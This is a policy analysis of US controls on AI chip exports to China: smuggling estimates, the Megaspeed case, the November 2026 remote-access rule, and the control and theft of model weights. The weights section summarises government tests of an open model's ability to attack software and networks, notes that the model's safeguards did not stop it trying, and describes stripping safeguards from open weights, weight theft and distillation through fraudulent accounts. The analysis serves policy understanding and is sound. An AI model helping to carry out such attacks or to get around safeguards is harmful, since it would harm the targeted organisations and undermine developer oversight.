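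The condition about American customers was hard to apply. IFP found little public evidence that selling Nvidia's existing stock of H200s would leave Americans short, since most large buyers had moved on to newer models. But making new H200s for China could reduce the supply of Nvidia's more powerful B200s, because both chips use the same kind of memory. IFP estimated that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. This estimate assumes that memory makers cannot increase their output at all, which was nearly true in 2026 but may not remain so.

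### 879,000 approvals and very few deliveries

In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing figures that the government normally keeps secret. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 H200 and MI325X chips to Chinese companies, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that exporters had asked to ship. Tencent was to get 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000. These four companies account for 31 per cent of the approved chips, and all are on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military.

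IFP had estimated that capping sales to China at half of American sales would allow between 787,000 and one million H200s. The approvals therefore came close to the maximum. IFP also calculated that a million H200s would give Chinese AI companies about four times as much computing power as all the AI chips China could make that year.

By May about ten Chinese companies had clearance to buy H200s, but none had received any. Kessler told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped the shipments.

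Much of the delay came from Beijing. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March 2026, then paused production while it waited for China to approve the imports. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, White House adviser David Sacks had said that China was "rejecting" the chip (Roy, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, 2026). Chinese officials had also resisted earlier Nvidia chips. They raised security concerns about the H20 after Washington let H20 sales resume in 2025, and they effectively blacklisted another chip Nvidia had designed for China.

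In 2020 Chinese regulators insisted that Nvidia let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its chips. By 2025 the Chinese government seemed to want those customers to buy from Huawei. The Congressional Research Service suspects that Beijing was also holding out for better chips and looser controls on memory. Either policy would make sense after Washington banned a chip in April and allowed it again in July. But Chinese companies had asked for far more H200s than Washington approved, so the reluctance came from their government.

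### What China bought legally

These sales make it hard to judge leakage from the number of American chips in China. Nvidia could sell the H800 there without a licence for about seven months in 2023, and later the H20 for more than a year. The 2022 rule permitted the sale of any H800s that DeepSeek bought before the rule changed, so if DeepSeek trained its model on those chips, nobody broke the law. Many of the American politicians alarmed by the model in early 2025 nevertheless took it as proof that the controls had leaked.

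Legal business with Chinese companies has continued. Observer, an American news site, reports that in the three months to 26 July 2026 Nvidia received $7.9 billion, about 8 per cent of its revenue, from customers headquartered in China. That figure does not show which products they bought or where they installed them, and few of the chips can have been H200s.

Leakage and legal sales call for different remedies. More customs inspectors would not have stopped exports of the H800 or the H20, because exporting them was legal at the time. BIS had to impose a new licence requirement to stop those sales, and both times Nvidia had already been selling the chips for months.

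### Did the thresholds chase the product?

In the 1990s, officials kept raising the limit on computers because ordinary machines kept reaching it. The limit on AI chips has a different history. The table gives each Nvidia chip's TPP and how the rules treated its sale to China.

| Chip | TPP | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Needs a licence from 2022 |
| H100 | 15,832 | Needs a licence from 2022 |
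| A800 | 4,992 | Free until late 2023 |
| H800 | 15,832 | Free until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Free until April 2025, licensed from August 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Licensed case by case from January 2026 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | Normally refused |

From 2022 to 2025, chipmakers adapted their products to the threshold. BIS never raised the figure of 4,800 and added lower ones, which it could do because no supplier outside its control made comparable chips in large numbers. That had not been true of computers in the 1990s. Consumer products did begin to reach the threshold. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video-game players, had a TPP of about 5,300, so the 2023 rule covered it even though BIS had tried to leave consumer chips out. Exporters could still send it to China without an individual licence if they notified BIS first and BIS did not object.

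In January 2026 BIS raised the TPP ceiling to 21,000 to fit the MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured the change by comparing the TPP of Nvidia's best chip, the B300, with that of the best chip it could sell to China. The ratio was 3.54 under the 2022 rule, when the best chip allowed was the H800, and 23.6 under the stricter thresholds that followed, when it was the H20. Permission to sell the H200 brought the ratio back to 3.54, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H800, which BIS had banned in 2023. The H200 is nonetheless the better chip, with faster memory and full-speed links.

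This time officials raised the limit without being forced to by ordinary products. Del Sozzo and colleagues rate the H200 as only slightly more powerful than Huawei's best chip, so foreign availability gives the decision some support. But Huawei could make so few of its chips that Chinese companies still tried to order millions from Nvidia.

The new ceiling will also become outdated. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every 1.43 years, and at that rate a gap of 3.54 times equals about two and a half years of progress. If BIS leaves the ceiling at 21,000, the H200 will fall further behind and Chinese buyers will have less reason to buy it. Nvidia would then have a strong interest in getting the limit raised again.

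## Smuggled chips, rented computing power and what the chip rules have achieved

Chinese companies that couldn't get a licence for Nvidia's best chips could still buy smuggled ones, which broke American export law, or rent time on chips in another country, which appeared to be legal until November 2026.

### How much smuggling?

The most detailed public estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a newer B200 counts as more than two. Epoch is 90 per cent confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China at the time, and the top of the range would be more than half.

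A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch estimated the total at each step separately, since the two should roughly agree.

To estimate how many chips were diverted, the researchers listed the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These cases involved about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers lowered this figure because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. They then raised it to about 530,000 H100-equivalents to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of the total had come to light.

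To estimate resale, they multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handled. For 2024, they assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For 2025, they used a wider range of sellers. They also allowed for larger sellers during the months when Washington blocked the H20, because the Financial Times had found over $1 billion of smuggled chips in that period. After they added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, the total was about 700,000 chips.

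The detection rate is the weakest part of the estimate. The known cases imply eight times as much smuggling if journalists and investigators have found 10 per cent of it than if they have found 80 per cent. Epoch based its central figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not resemble those for chip smuggling. Its report gives the range as 10–80 per cent in the main text but 10–60 per cent in a note.

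Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total, and Epoch acknowledged that most of the allegations it used were unproven. Combining the two methods also made the estimate look more certain than it is. Epoch averaged random draws from both, and because a low draw from one was usually paired with a higher draw from the other, the combined range was narrower than either. That is reasonable if the errors are independent, but both methods used some of the same press reports, and if those reports exaggerate, both estimates are too high.

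Epoch's figures are fairly close to earlier ones, as its comparison in this table shows. The 2024 figure in the middle column comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The others come from an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, who built on the CNAS figure.

| Period and unit | Earlier estimate (90% range) | Epoch AI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
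| 2025, chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Through 2025, H100-equivalents | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Epoch took much of its resale model from CNAS, so their estimates are not fully independent and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The estimates differ more in H100-equivalents than in number of chips because Epoch thinks more of the smuggled chips were the newest models.

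CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) also reports a more direct check, a search of three Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed to have implied about 100,000 H100s, but the paper calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers could have been advertising the same chips.

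C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, counted only chips that documents mention by name. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together these come to about $15 million, while Epoch's estimate implies many billions. The two findings don't conflict, because smugglers rarely name banned chips on customs forms. For the same reason, the C4ADS findings are much better evidence of the routes than of the amounts.

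### Charges and guilty pleas

The American cases range from small resellers to a large manufacturer. In Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025, the Texas company Hao Global pleaded guilty. Epoch AI infers from the company's plea agreement that 1,776 H100s probably reached China.

The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors charged several of its employees, including an executive, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a front company. The indictment alleges that most of the front company's orders went to China, but it gives specifics only for $510 million worth of servers, which it alleges arrived in April and May 2025. These are only charges, and Epoch allowed for the possibility that just half of the $2.5 billion in servers reached China. By November 2026 prosecutors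 had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

The methods in these cases are mostly old. Chinese sellers told reporters they used shell companies abroad and labelled shipments as tea or toys. The buyer's papers were as easy to falsify as those Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg showed their governments in the 1980s.

In 2024, BIS had only about a dozen officers abroad to visit buyers and check that exported goods were where they should be. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three cases reported in the press, while BIS had about $55 million a year for all its export enforcement. CNAS also thinks that more enforcement would pay for itself, since several of the cases could each have brought a fine of over $200 million.

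### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, ran data centres in Malaysia and became one of Nvidia's largest customers in South-East Asia. By November 2025 it had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 processors. But when Nvidia catalogued the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000.

Epoch's database counts the missing 50,000 chips as possible smuggling, but a gap in an inventory doesn't show where they went. Some may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia didn't visit, and Epoch's model allows that none may have gone to China. C4ADS examined the company's complicated ownership and concluded only that its ultimate owners "may have ties" to China.

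In November 2026 the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) published a timeline of an open investigation into Megaspeed, which was an unusual step. Commerce began investigating in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that month. The Justice Department then led a criminal investigation, but the two departments announced no charges in their joint statement.

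Megaspeed denies breaking the law and told the Associated Press it had hired outside lawyers to investigate. The New York Times reported that Commerce's own inquiry had stopped after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators and said senior officials approved. Commerce officials replied that their superiors had not interfered or told anyone to share information with Nvidia. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*, a Taiwanese news report by 黃 (2026), includes both accounts.

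On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) says BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not find that any had occurred. One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. According to Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens*, Alibaba called the listing a mistake and said it had never diverted controlled chips.

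The listing may have changed little. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls at the National Security Council, objected that BIS hadn't applied the foreign direct product rule to Megaspeed, so the company might still buy chips made outside the United States. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) notes that this depends on whether another rule covers the chips, and by then BIS had imposed a separate licence requirement on advanced chips for all three countries. Nvidia had also stopped selling to Megaspeed seventeen months before the listing. The listing served mainly as a warning to other suppliers, and it came more than two years after Megaspeed began importing chips on a large scale.

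Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during the controversy. The board reinstated him eleven days later and said, after hearing from senior American officials, that his return posed no national security risk. The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that independent directors will continue their investigation. The board also set up a committee on national security and export controls, and the company began looking for a chief compliance officer.

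### Renting chips abroad

Renting banned chips abroad appeared legal because BIS had advised for years that supplying computing power was a service outside its regulations. The provider wasn't sending the customer any goods, software or technology.

In October 2023 BIS extended its chip controls to cover exports to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule clearly covered a Chinese company's own data centre in Singapore, but it was less clear whether it covered a Singaporean company with Chinese customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the world's largest importers of advanced AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but a data centre that could rent them to Chinese customers, apparently legally, had less reason to risk sending them there.

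Nobody has published a good estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, and Epoch's smuggling figures exclude it. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, Senator Maria Cantwell cited press reports that Alibaba and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, had trained AI models on Nvidia chips in foreign data centres.

Renting out chips leaves the controlling government with more power than selling them, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer, whereas a company that owns a chip can use it for years. For this reason Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, writing for CNAS, argued that America should rent chips to China instead of selling them. Their argument is strongest when the provider is an American company, or one that Washington can pressure, and when someone checks what the customer is doing.

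### The rule of November 2026

BIS filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026 and put it into effect three days later. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the limit of 12 million TPP for companies based in China and other countries under an American arms embargo binds the data centre's operator as well as the exporter. In H100s, the limit is:

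12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre can therefore supply up to 757 H100s to such companies without a licence. The limit is 214 chips for Nvidia's newer B300, which has a TPP of about 56,000.

This is a lot of computing power for a university but very little for a leading AI company. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model, released in late 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips for about two months, using about 2.8 million chip-hours. The H800 has the same TPP as the H100. With 757 chips, the same work would take about five months. The limit therefore slows a project of that size but doesn't prevent it. It is a much greater obstacle to training the far larger models that leading companies now build.

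The rule counts "linked data centers" together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting connected chips between two buildings. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers indirect access, such as when a company outside China rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. But a Chinese company could still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators, which would be awkward for training a model but fine for running many copies of a finished one.

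Enforcement depends on operators knowing what their customers do. The exemption for systems that recommend products or posts applies only if the customer uses the computing power for nothing else, and it excludes anything that generates text, images or software. The same chips can do both, and an operator in Johor may have trouble telling which a customer is doing. Operators that already exceed the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, which reduces the benefit of signing contracts before the rule arrived. Reuters reported that some Chinese companies were trying to do this.

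BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where it considers the risk of diversion unusually high. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. According to Holland & Knight, chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they are going to approved organisations. The US government threatened import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion.

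The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order had changed the government's term. The new term doesn't refer to a more advanced kind of AI, and the controlled "SI" chips include the H100, which dates from 2022.

The rule's legal basis is open to dispute. BIS now says that the words "for an entity" have, since 2023, covered remote access by a Chinese company that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power, and it urged companies that had broken the rule to report themselves. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier advice. WilmerHale notes in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress.

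The government seems to have been divided over the rule. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Nvidia had lobbied against it, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

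### Checking where a chip is

An inspector can visit a data centre and count the chips, but someone may move them the following week. CNAS wants chip designers to add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China, and thinks BIS could make regular proof a condition of an export licence. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location verification for advanced chips sent abroad.

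One method relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message that only the chip with a particular secret key can answer, and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 10 milliseconds, the message and reply can have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres in total, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. That rules out mainland China, whose nearest point is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

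A slow reply proves much less, since the network may be congested. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip so that it never replied. The authorities would then know which chip was missing and who had bought it, though not where it was. In a case like Megaspeed's, they would at least have had a list of serial numbers instead of a disputed inventory.

Location verification cannot detect remote access, because a rented chip in Malaysia is still in Malaysia. Electricity records could also help detect smuggling. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them at full power would use 35 megawatts. An operator that claimed to be running that many but used far less electricity could be asked to account for the chips. American officials have also reportedly hidden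 trackers in some chip shipments.

### Have the controls worked?

China has far less AI computing power than the United States. Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 per cent of the world's. That would give China roughly 9 per cent of the world total, or 2 million H100-equivalents. Without the smuggled chips, its share would have been about 6 per cent. These figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

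Chinese companies clearly want more AI chips. Exporters had asked to ship them 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, which would have supplied more computing power than Epoch estimates the whole country had at the end of 2025. Buyers who expect rationing often ask for more than they need, so true demand was probably lower. But it's hard to believe these companies already had all the chips they could use.

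Domestic factories couldn't make up the difference either, since Huawei's output was only a small fraction of Nvidia's. Some of Huawei's chips weren't made in China. CNAS's count of Huawei's supply includes chips made by TSMC, which American officials were investigating over them. The November rule makes it harder for foreign chip factories to assume that an unfamiliar customer's design needs no licence.

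The best evidence that the controls affected Chinese AI developers is their continued dependence on American chips. CNAS looked at 22 notable AI models that Chinese organisations had developed on their own by 2025 and whose hardware was known, and found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips. The developers would presumably have bought more Nvidia chips if they could, but the figure also shows that the controls were far from cutting them off from American chips.

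DeepSeek's success, apparently with legally sold chips, is weak evidence against the controls, because American companies with many more chips can also use its methods for getting more out of each one. If everyone becomes twice as efficient, a company with ten times the hardware still has ten times the computing power. But if the aim is to keep China from building a model with a particular ability, such as helping with cyberattacks, efficiency matters a great deal, because building such a model takes fewer chips every year.

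The evidence from prices is mixed. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips could cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so even successful smuggling was expensive. Yet the Financial Times reported in September 2024 that renting Nvidia chips was cheaper in China than in the United States. This suggests there was no severe shortage at the time, at least among small customers, but it is little evidence of whether anyone could assemble tens of thousands of the newest chips in one place.

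The controls gave Chinese chipmakers extra customers, which may have encouraged investment, but Beijing was already subsidising the industry before 2022, so some of that investment would have happened anyway. Beijing has also resisted imports of the H20 and H200. China's chip shortage began with American rules but is now partly due to Chinese policy, so lifting the rules wouldn't necessarily end it.

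The effect of the controls can't be measured directly because no one can observe what would have happened without them. It is unclear how many chips Chinese companies would have bought, and whether Nvidia could have made those chips without taking them from other customers. It is also unclear how quickly Huawei would have grown while competing with Nvidia, and whether Beijing would have restricted imports anyway to protect Huawei. The controls have probably left China with substantially less computing power than it would otherwise have had by 2026. Whether they still have that effect in ten years depends mostly on what Chinese chip factories can produce by then.

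It is even harder to tell whether the controls have achieved their main purpose of holding back China's armed forces. No public evidence shows that a shortage of chips delayed any Chinese weapon or military system. Most of the institutions that bought the 56 chips C4ADS found have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. A few dozen chips can't train a leading AI model, but they can support a good deal of laboratory research. A military laboratory can get that many far more easily than a company can get the 100,000 it needs.

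## Model weights: copying, open release and distillation

A company that can't get enough chips to train a leading AI model could instead get the weights of one that somebody else has trained. The design and supporting code of most models are public or fairly easy to work out, so the weights are the part worth stealing.

In some ways weights are easier to control than chips. Few companies can afford to produce the best ones, and a developer can keep the file on its own computers and sell only the model's answers, whereas a chip maker usually sells the chip itself. But someone who steals a weights file once can copy it, while a smuggler has to steal or buy every chip. The developer can't recall the copies, and it may not notice the theft because it still has the original.

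### A small file and a large machine

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. If each parameter takes one byte, the file is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a consumer hard drive.

Using the file takes much more equipment. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so just holding the model would take 35 of them, and in practice an operator would use five servers with eight chips each. Training takes far more still. The last row of the table is for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the first American control on weights, on chips assumed to run at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

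| Task | Rough requirement |
|---|---|
| Store Kimi K3's weights | One hard drive |
| Copy them over a 10-gigabit connection | 37 minutes |
| Run one copy | 40 H100s |
| Train a model with 10²⁶ operations | 25,000 H100s for nearly four months |

One running copy can serve many people at once, but a service for a whole country needs thousands. The 757 H100s that a foreign data centre may rent to Chinese companies without a licence would run 18 copies of a model this size. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had moved into China by the end of 2025 would run more than 16,000. A shortage of chips limits a company with millions of customers much more than an intelligence agency that needs a few dozen copies.

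### Category 4E091

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced the first American control on model weights, category 4E091. The same rule would have required licences to export chips to almost every country. Category 4E091 covered the weights of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. The count included fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, but not data collection.

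Sending such weights to any country would have needed a licence. Companies from the United States and 18 partner countries would have been exempt if they met certain security requirements, and they could have stored the weights in most other countries too. BIS would normally have refused a licence for a buyer from anywhere else, including India and Brazil. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights that a foreign company had trained on chips under American jurisdiction. Using a model over the internet would have needed no new permission.

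BIS argued that a single leak could do extreme harm. A terrorist group with the weights could gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities", and others could copy the file from there. Anyone with the weights can also more easily remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. A rival who obtained only the design and code would still need thousands of advanced chips to train its own weights.

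The threshold was 10²⁶ operations because weights from smaller training runs were already stored around the world, and foreign developers had comparable models. BIS treated the amount of training as a reasonable stand-in for ability and said it would consider better measures. Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes* quotes Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objecting that a lot of training "does not make [AI] intelligent or risky" by itself. DeepSeek's V3 supports his objection, since the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported imply roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a twenty-fifth of the threshold, yet the company's models were good enough to alarm Washington. Mittelsteadt also said that every existing model was below the threshold, but this was probably wrong by then, because Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, had used several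 times the threshold.

The control exempted published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold, and it judged that "for now" the benefits of publication outweighed the risks. Small research groups could study the safety of open models and develop defences, and small companies had used them to build many of the leading translation programs. Developers could also train a published model further, up to a limit, without bringing the result under the control.

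BIS went further and exempted any closed model that was less capable than the best open one, since there would be no reason to steal it. In the 1990s, officials had to keep raising the limit for computer controls by hand. Under 4E091, each better open model would have raised the limit automatically, even if its developer was Chinese. But the control on any particular closed model would have lasted only until an open model caught up. The exemptions also meant that a company would have needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in Brazil, but not to post them publicly online.

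The category would probably have changed little at first, because BIS itself thought developers already guarded their most advanced closed weights. It would mainly have set security conditions for copies stored abroad and stopped developers from selling copies outside the partner countries. BIS also waived the deemed-export rule for people employed by American and partner-country companies, so a Chinese researcher at a laboratory in California could have worked with the weights without a licence.

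Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* calls the restrictions on weights "first-of-its-kind", but nobody had to comply with them, because the Commerce Department decided two days before the compliance deadline not to enforce any of the rule. The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's auditors, found that the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026 and that the department should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress.

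Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions that BIS removed on 19 November 2026. BIS's announcement of the November rule did not mention weights. Unpublished American weights are still "subject to" the export regulations, so a developer should still need a licence to send them to a company on the Entity List.

### Theft

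Licensing rules do nothing to stop a thief, so the protection of closed weights depends on the developer's own security. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) set out five levels of security in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Each level describes the attackers that a developer should be able to keep out:

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target |
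| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | The most capable states, in a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

RAND's researchers recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and watching for disloyal employees. They thought reaching security level 5 would require help from governments and years of further research.

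Developers have said more about the security they aim for than about the security they achieve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted a security standard intended to stop criminal groups and most other attackers. The standard was not intended to stop sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted Anthropic, which puts it at about RAND's level 3. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels as targets for models with certain dangerous abilities. Neither is an outside audit of the developer's security. A developer at level 3 should expect to lose its weights to a capable state that tries hard enough, and China is the state that American export controls mainly target.

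The file's size gives the developer some protection. If a company limits traffic leaving its weights servers to 10 megabits a second, copying 2.8 terabytes takes 26 days, so staff have that long to notice. This protection weakens as developers learn to fit the same ability into smaller files.

The best-known leaks so far came from people who had received weights legitimately. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a version of one of its models. These cases resemble diversion more than theft, which suggests that licensing the recipients of weights, as 4E091 would have done, addresses a real weakness. They are poor evidence of how often states steal weights, because a state would have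 no reason to publish what it took.

AI is also making break-ins cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how AI models performed in a simulated attack on a company's network. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress to completing more than half of the attack, at about £65 per attempt. None finished it, and their activity was fairly easy to detect. But RAND's levels rank attackers partly by money and skilled staff, and a criminal group that can pay to use AI for some of that skill may threaten companies that prepared only for weaker attackers.

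### Open release

Some developers publish their models' weights, so nobody has to steal them. Meta led the way among large American companies, but Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba now publish many of the strongest open models. Keeping weights closed therefore protects only the lead that closed models have over open ones.

Epoch AI estimated this lead at about a year in late 2024, about three months in October 2025 and about four months in May 2026, so it shrank quickly but may have stopped shrinking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks.

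Researchers measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking an open model's score on a set of tests and finding when a closed model first reached it. Test scores can understate the lag, because developers can train models to do well on well-known tests. The comparison also leaves out closed models that companies use internally but haven't released. And an average score can hide a large gap in one dangerous ability, which may matter more to a government than overall performance.

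A four-month lead is very short for export control. BIS gave companies four months to prepare for its January 2025 rule. By the time they had to comply, open models might have matched the newest closed models at the time BIS published the rule.

### The tests of Kimi K3

Officials could examine Kimi K3, a strong open model, before anyone could download it. Moonshot made the model available on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. Woodward and Rogoyski report the results.

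One test measured models' progress towards working attacks on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, and the previous best open model scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any program on the victim's computer. The best closed models reached it on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

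The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the ability to break into a weakly defended network without human help is no longer limited to a small group of closed models. One success in ten attempts shows that this is possible, but the true success rate could be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. If it is one in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, though a real company might notice the early failures and respond.

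The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. This is the right comparison for a thief who has taken the weights, but an ordinary criminal would have to use a closed model with its safeguards on, through an account the company can close. The same criminal could run an open model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards. For them, the gap in usefulness may be much smaller than the gap in test scores, and the open model may already be more useful for some tasks.

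Category 4E091 would not have stopped Kimi K3 even if BIS had enforced it. The model could have fallen under American jurisdiction if Moonshot had trained it on American-designed chips using enough operations, but publishing the weights would have exempted it.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer copies part of a closed model's ability by sending it a large number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Companies openly use this standard technique to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American developers object when competitors distill their models, which the developers' terms of service forbid.

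In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had evidence of DeepSeek using its models in this way. Anthropic published a more detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

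The evidence for these claims is in the companies' own account records, which outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for tighter chip controls, which it already supported. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the R1 model in September 2025, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that its underlying model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by AI. Some copying may therefore be unintentional.

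Outsiders can check how well distillation works, because DeepSeek also distilled R1 into smaller models and published them. Its researchers took a model from Alibaba's Qwen family with 32 billion parameters and trained it on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions. The resulting model scored 72.6 per cent on the 2024 questions from an American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1. When the researchers trained the same Qwen model by trial and error, without R1's answers, it scored only 47 per cent. Distillation therefore closed more than three-quarters of the gap between that score and R1's, using a small fraction of the number of examples that Anthropic says the Chinese companies collected.

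That case was favourable because mathematics problems have answers that are easy to check and DeepSeek had full access to R1's reasoning. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found much less transfer in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. The models learned ChatGPT's style, and people who compared the results often liked the imitations as much as the original. But on tests of knowledge and skill, the imitations closed little of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks well represented in the copied answers.

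Distillation seems to work best when the copier already has a capable model and wants to improve it at particular tasks. Moonshot and DeepSeek already have such models. A small group without one would need to start from an open model. Nobody has publicly measured how much of Kimi K3's ability came from Claude. Building a stronger model than the leaders have still requires a large training run, so distillation helps a company short of chips follow the leaders more than overtake them.

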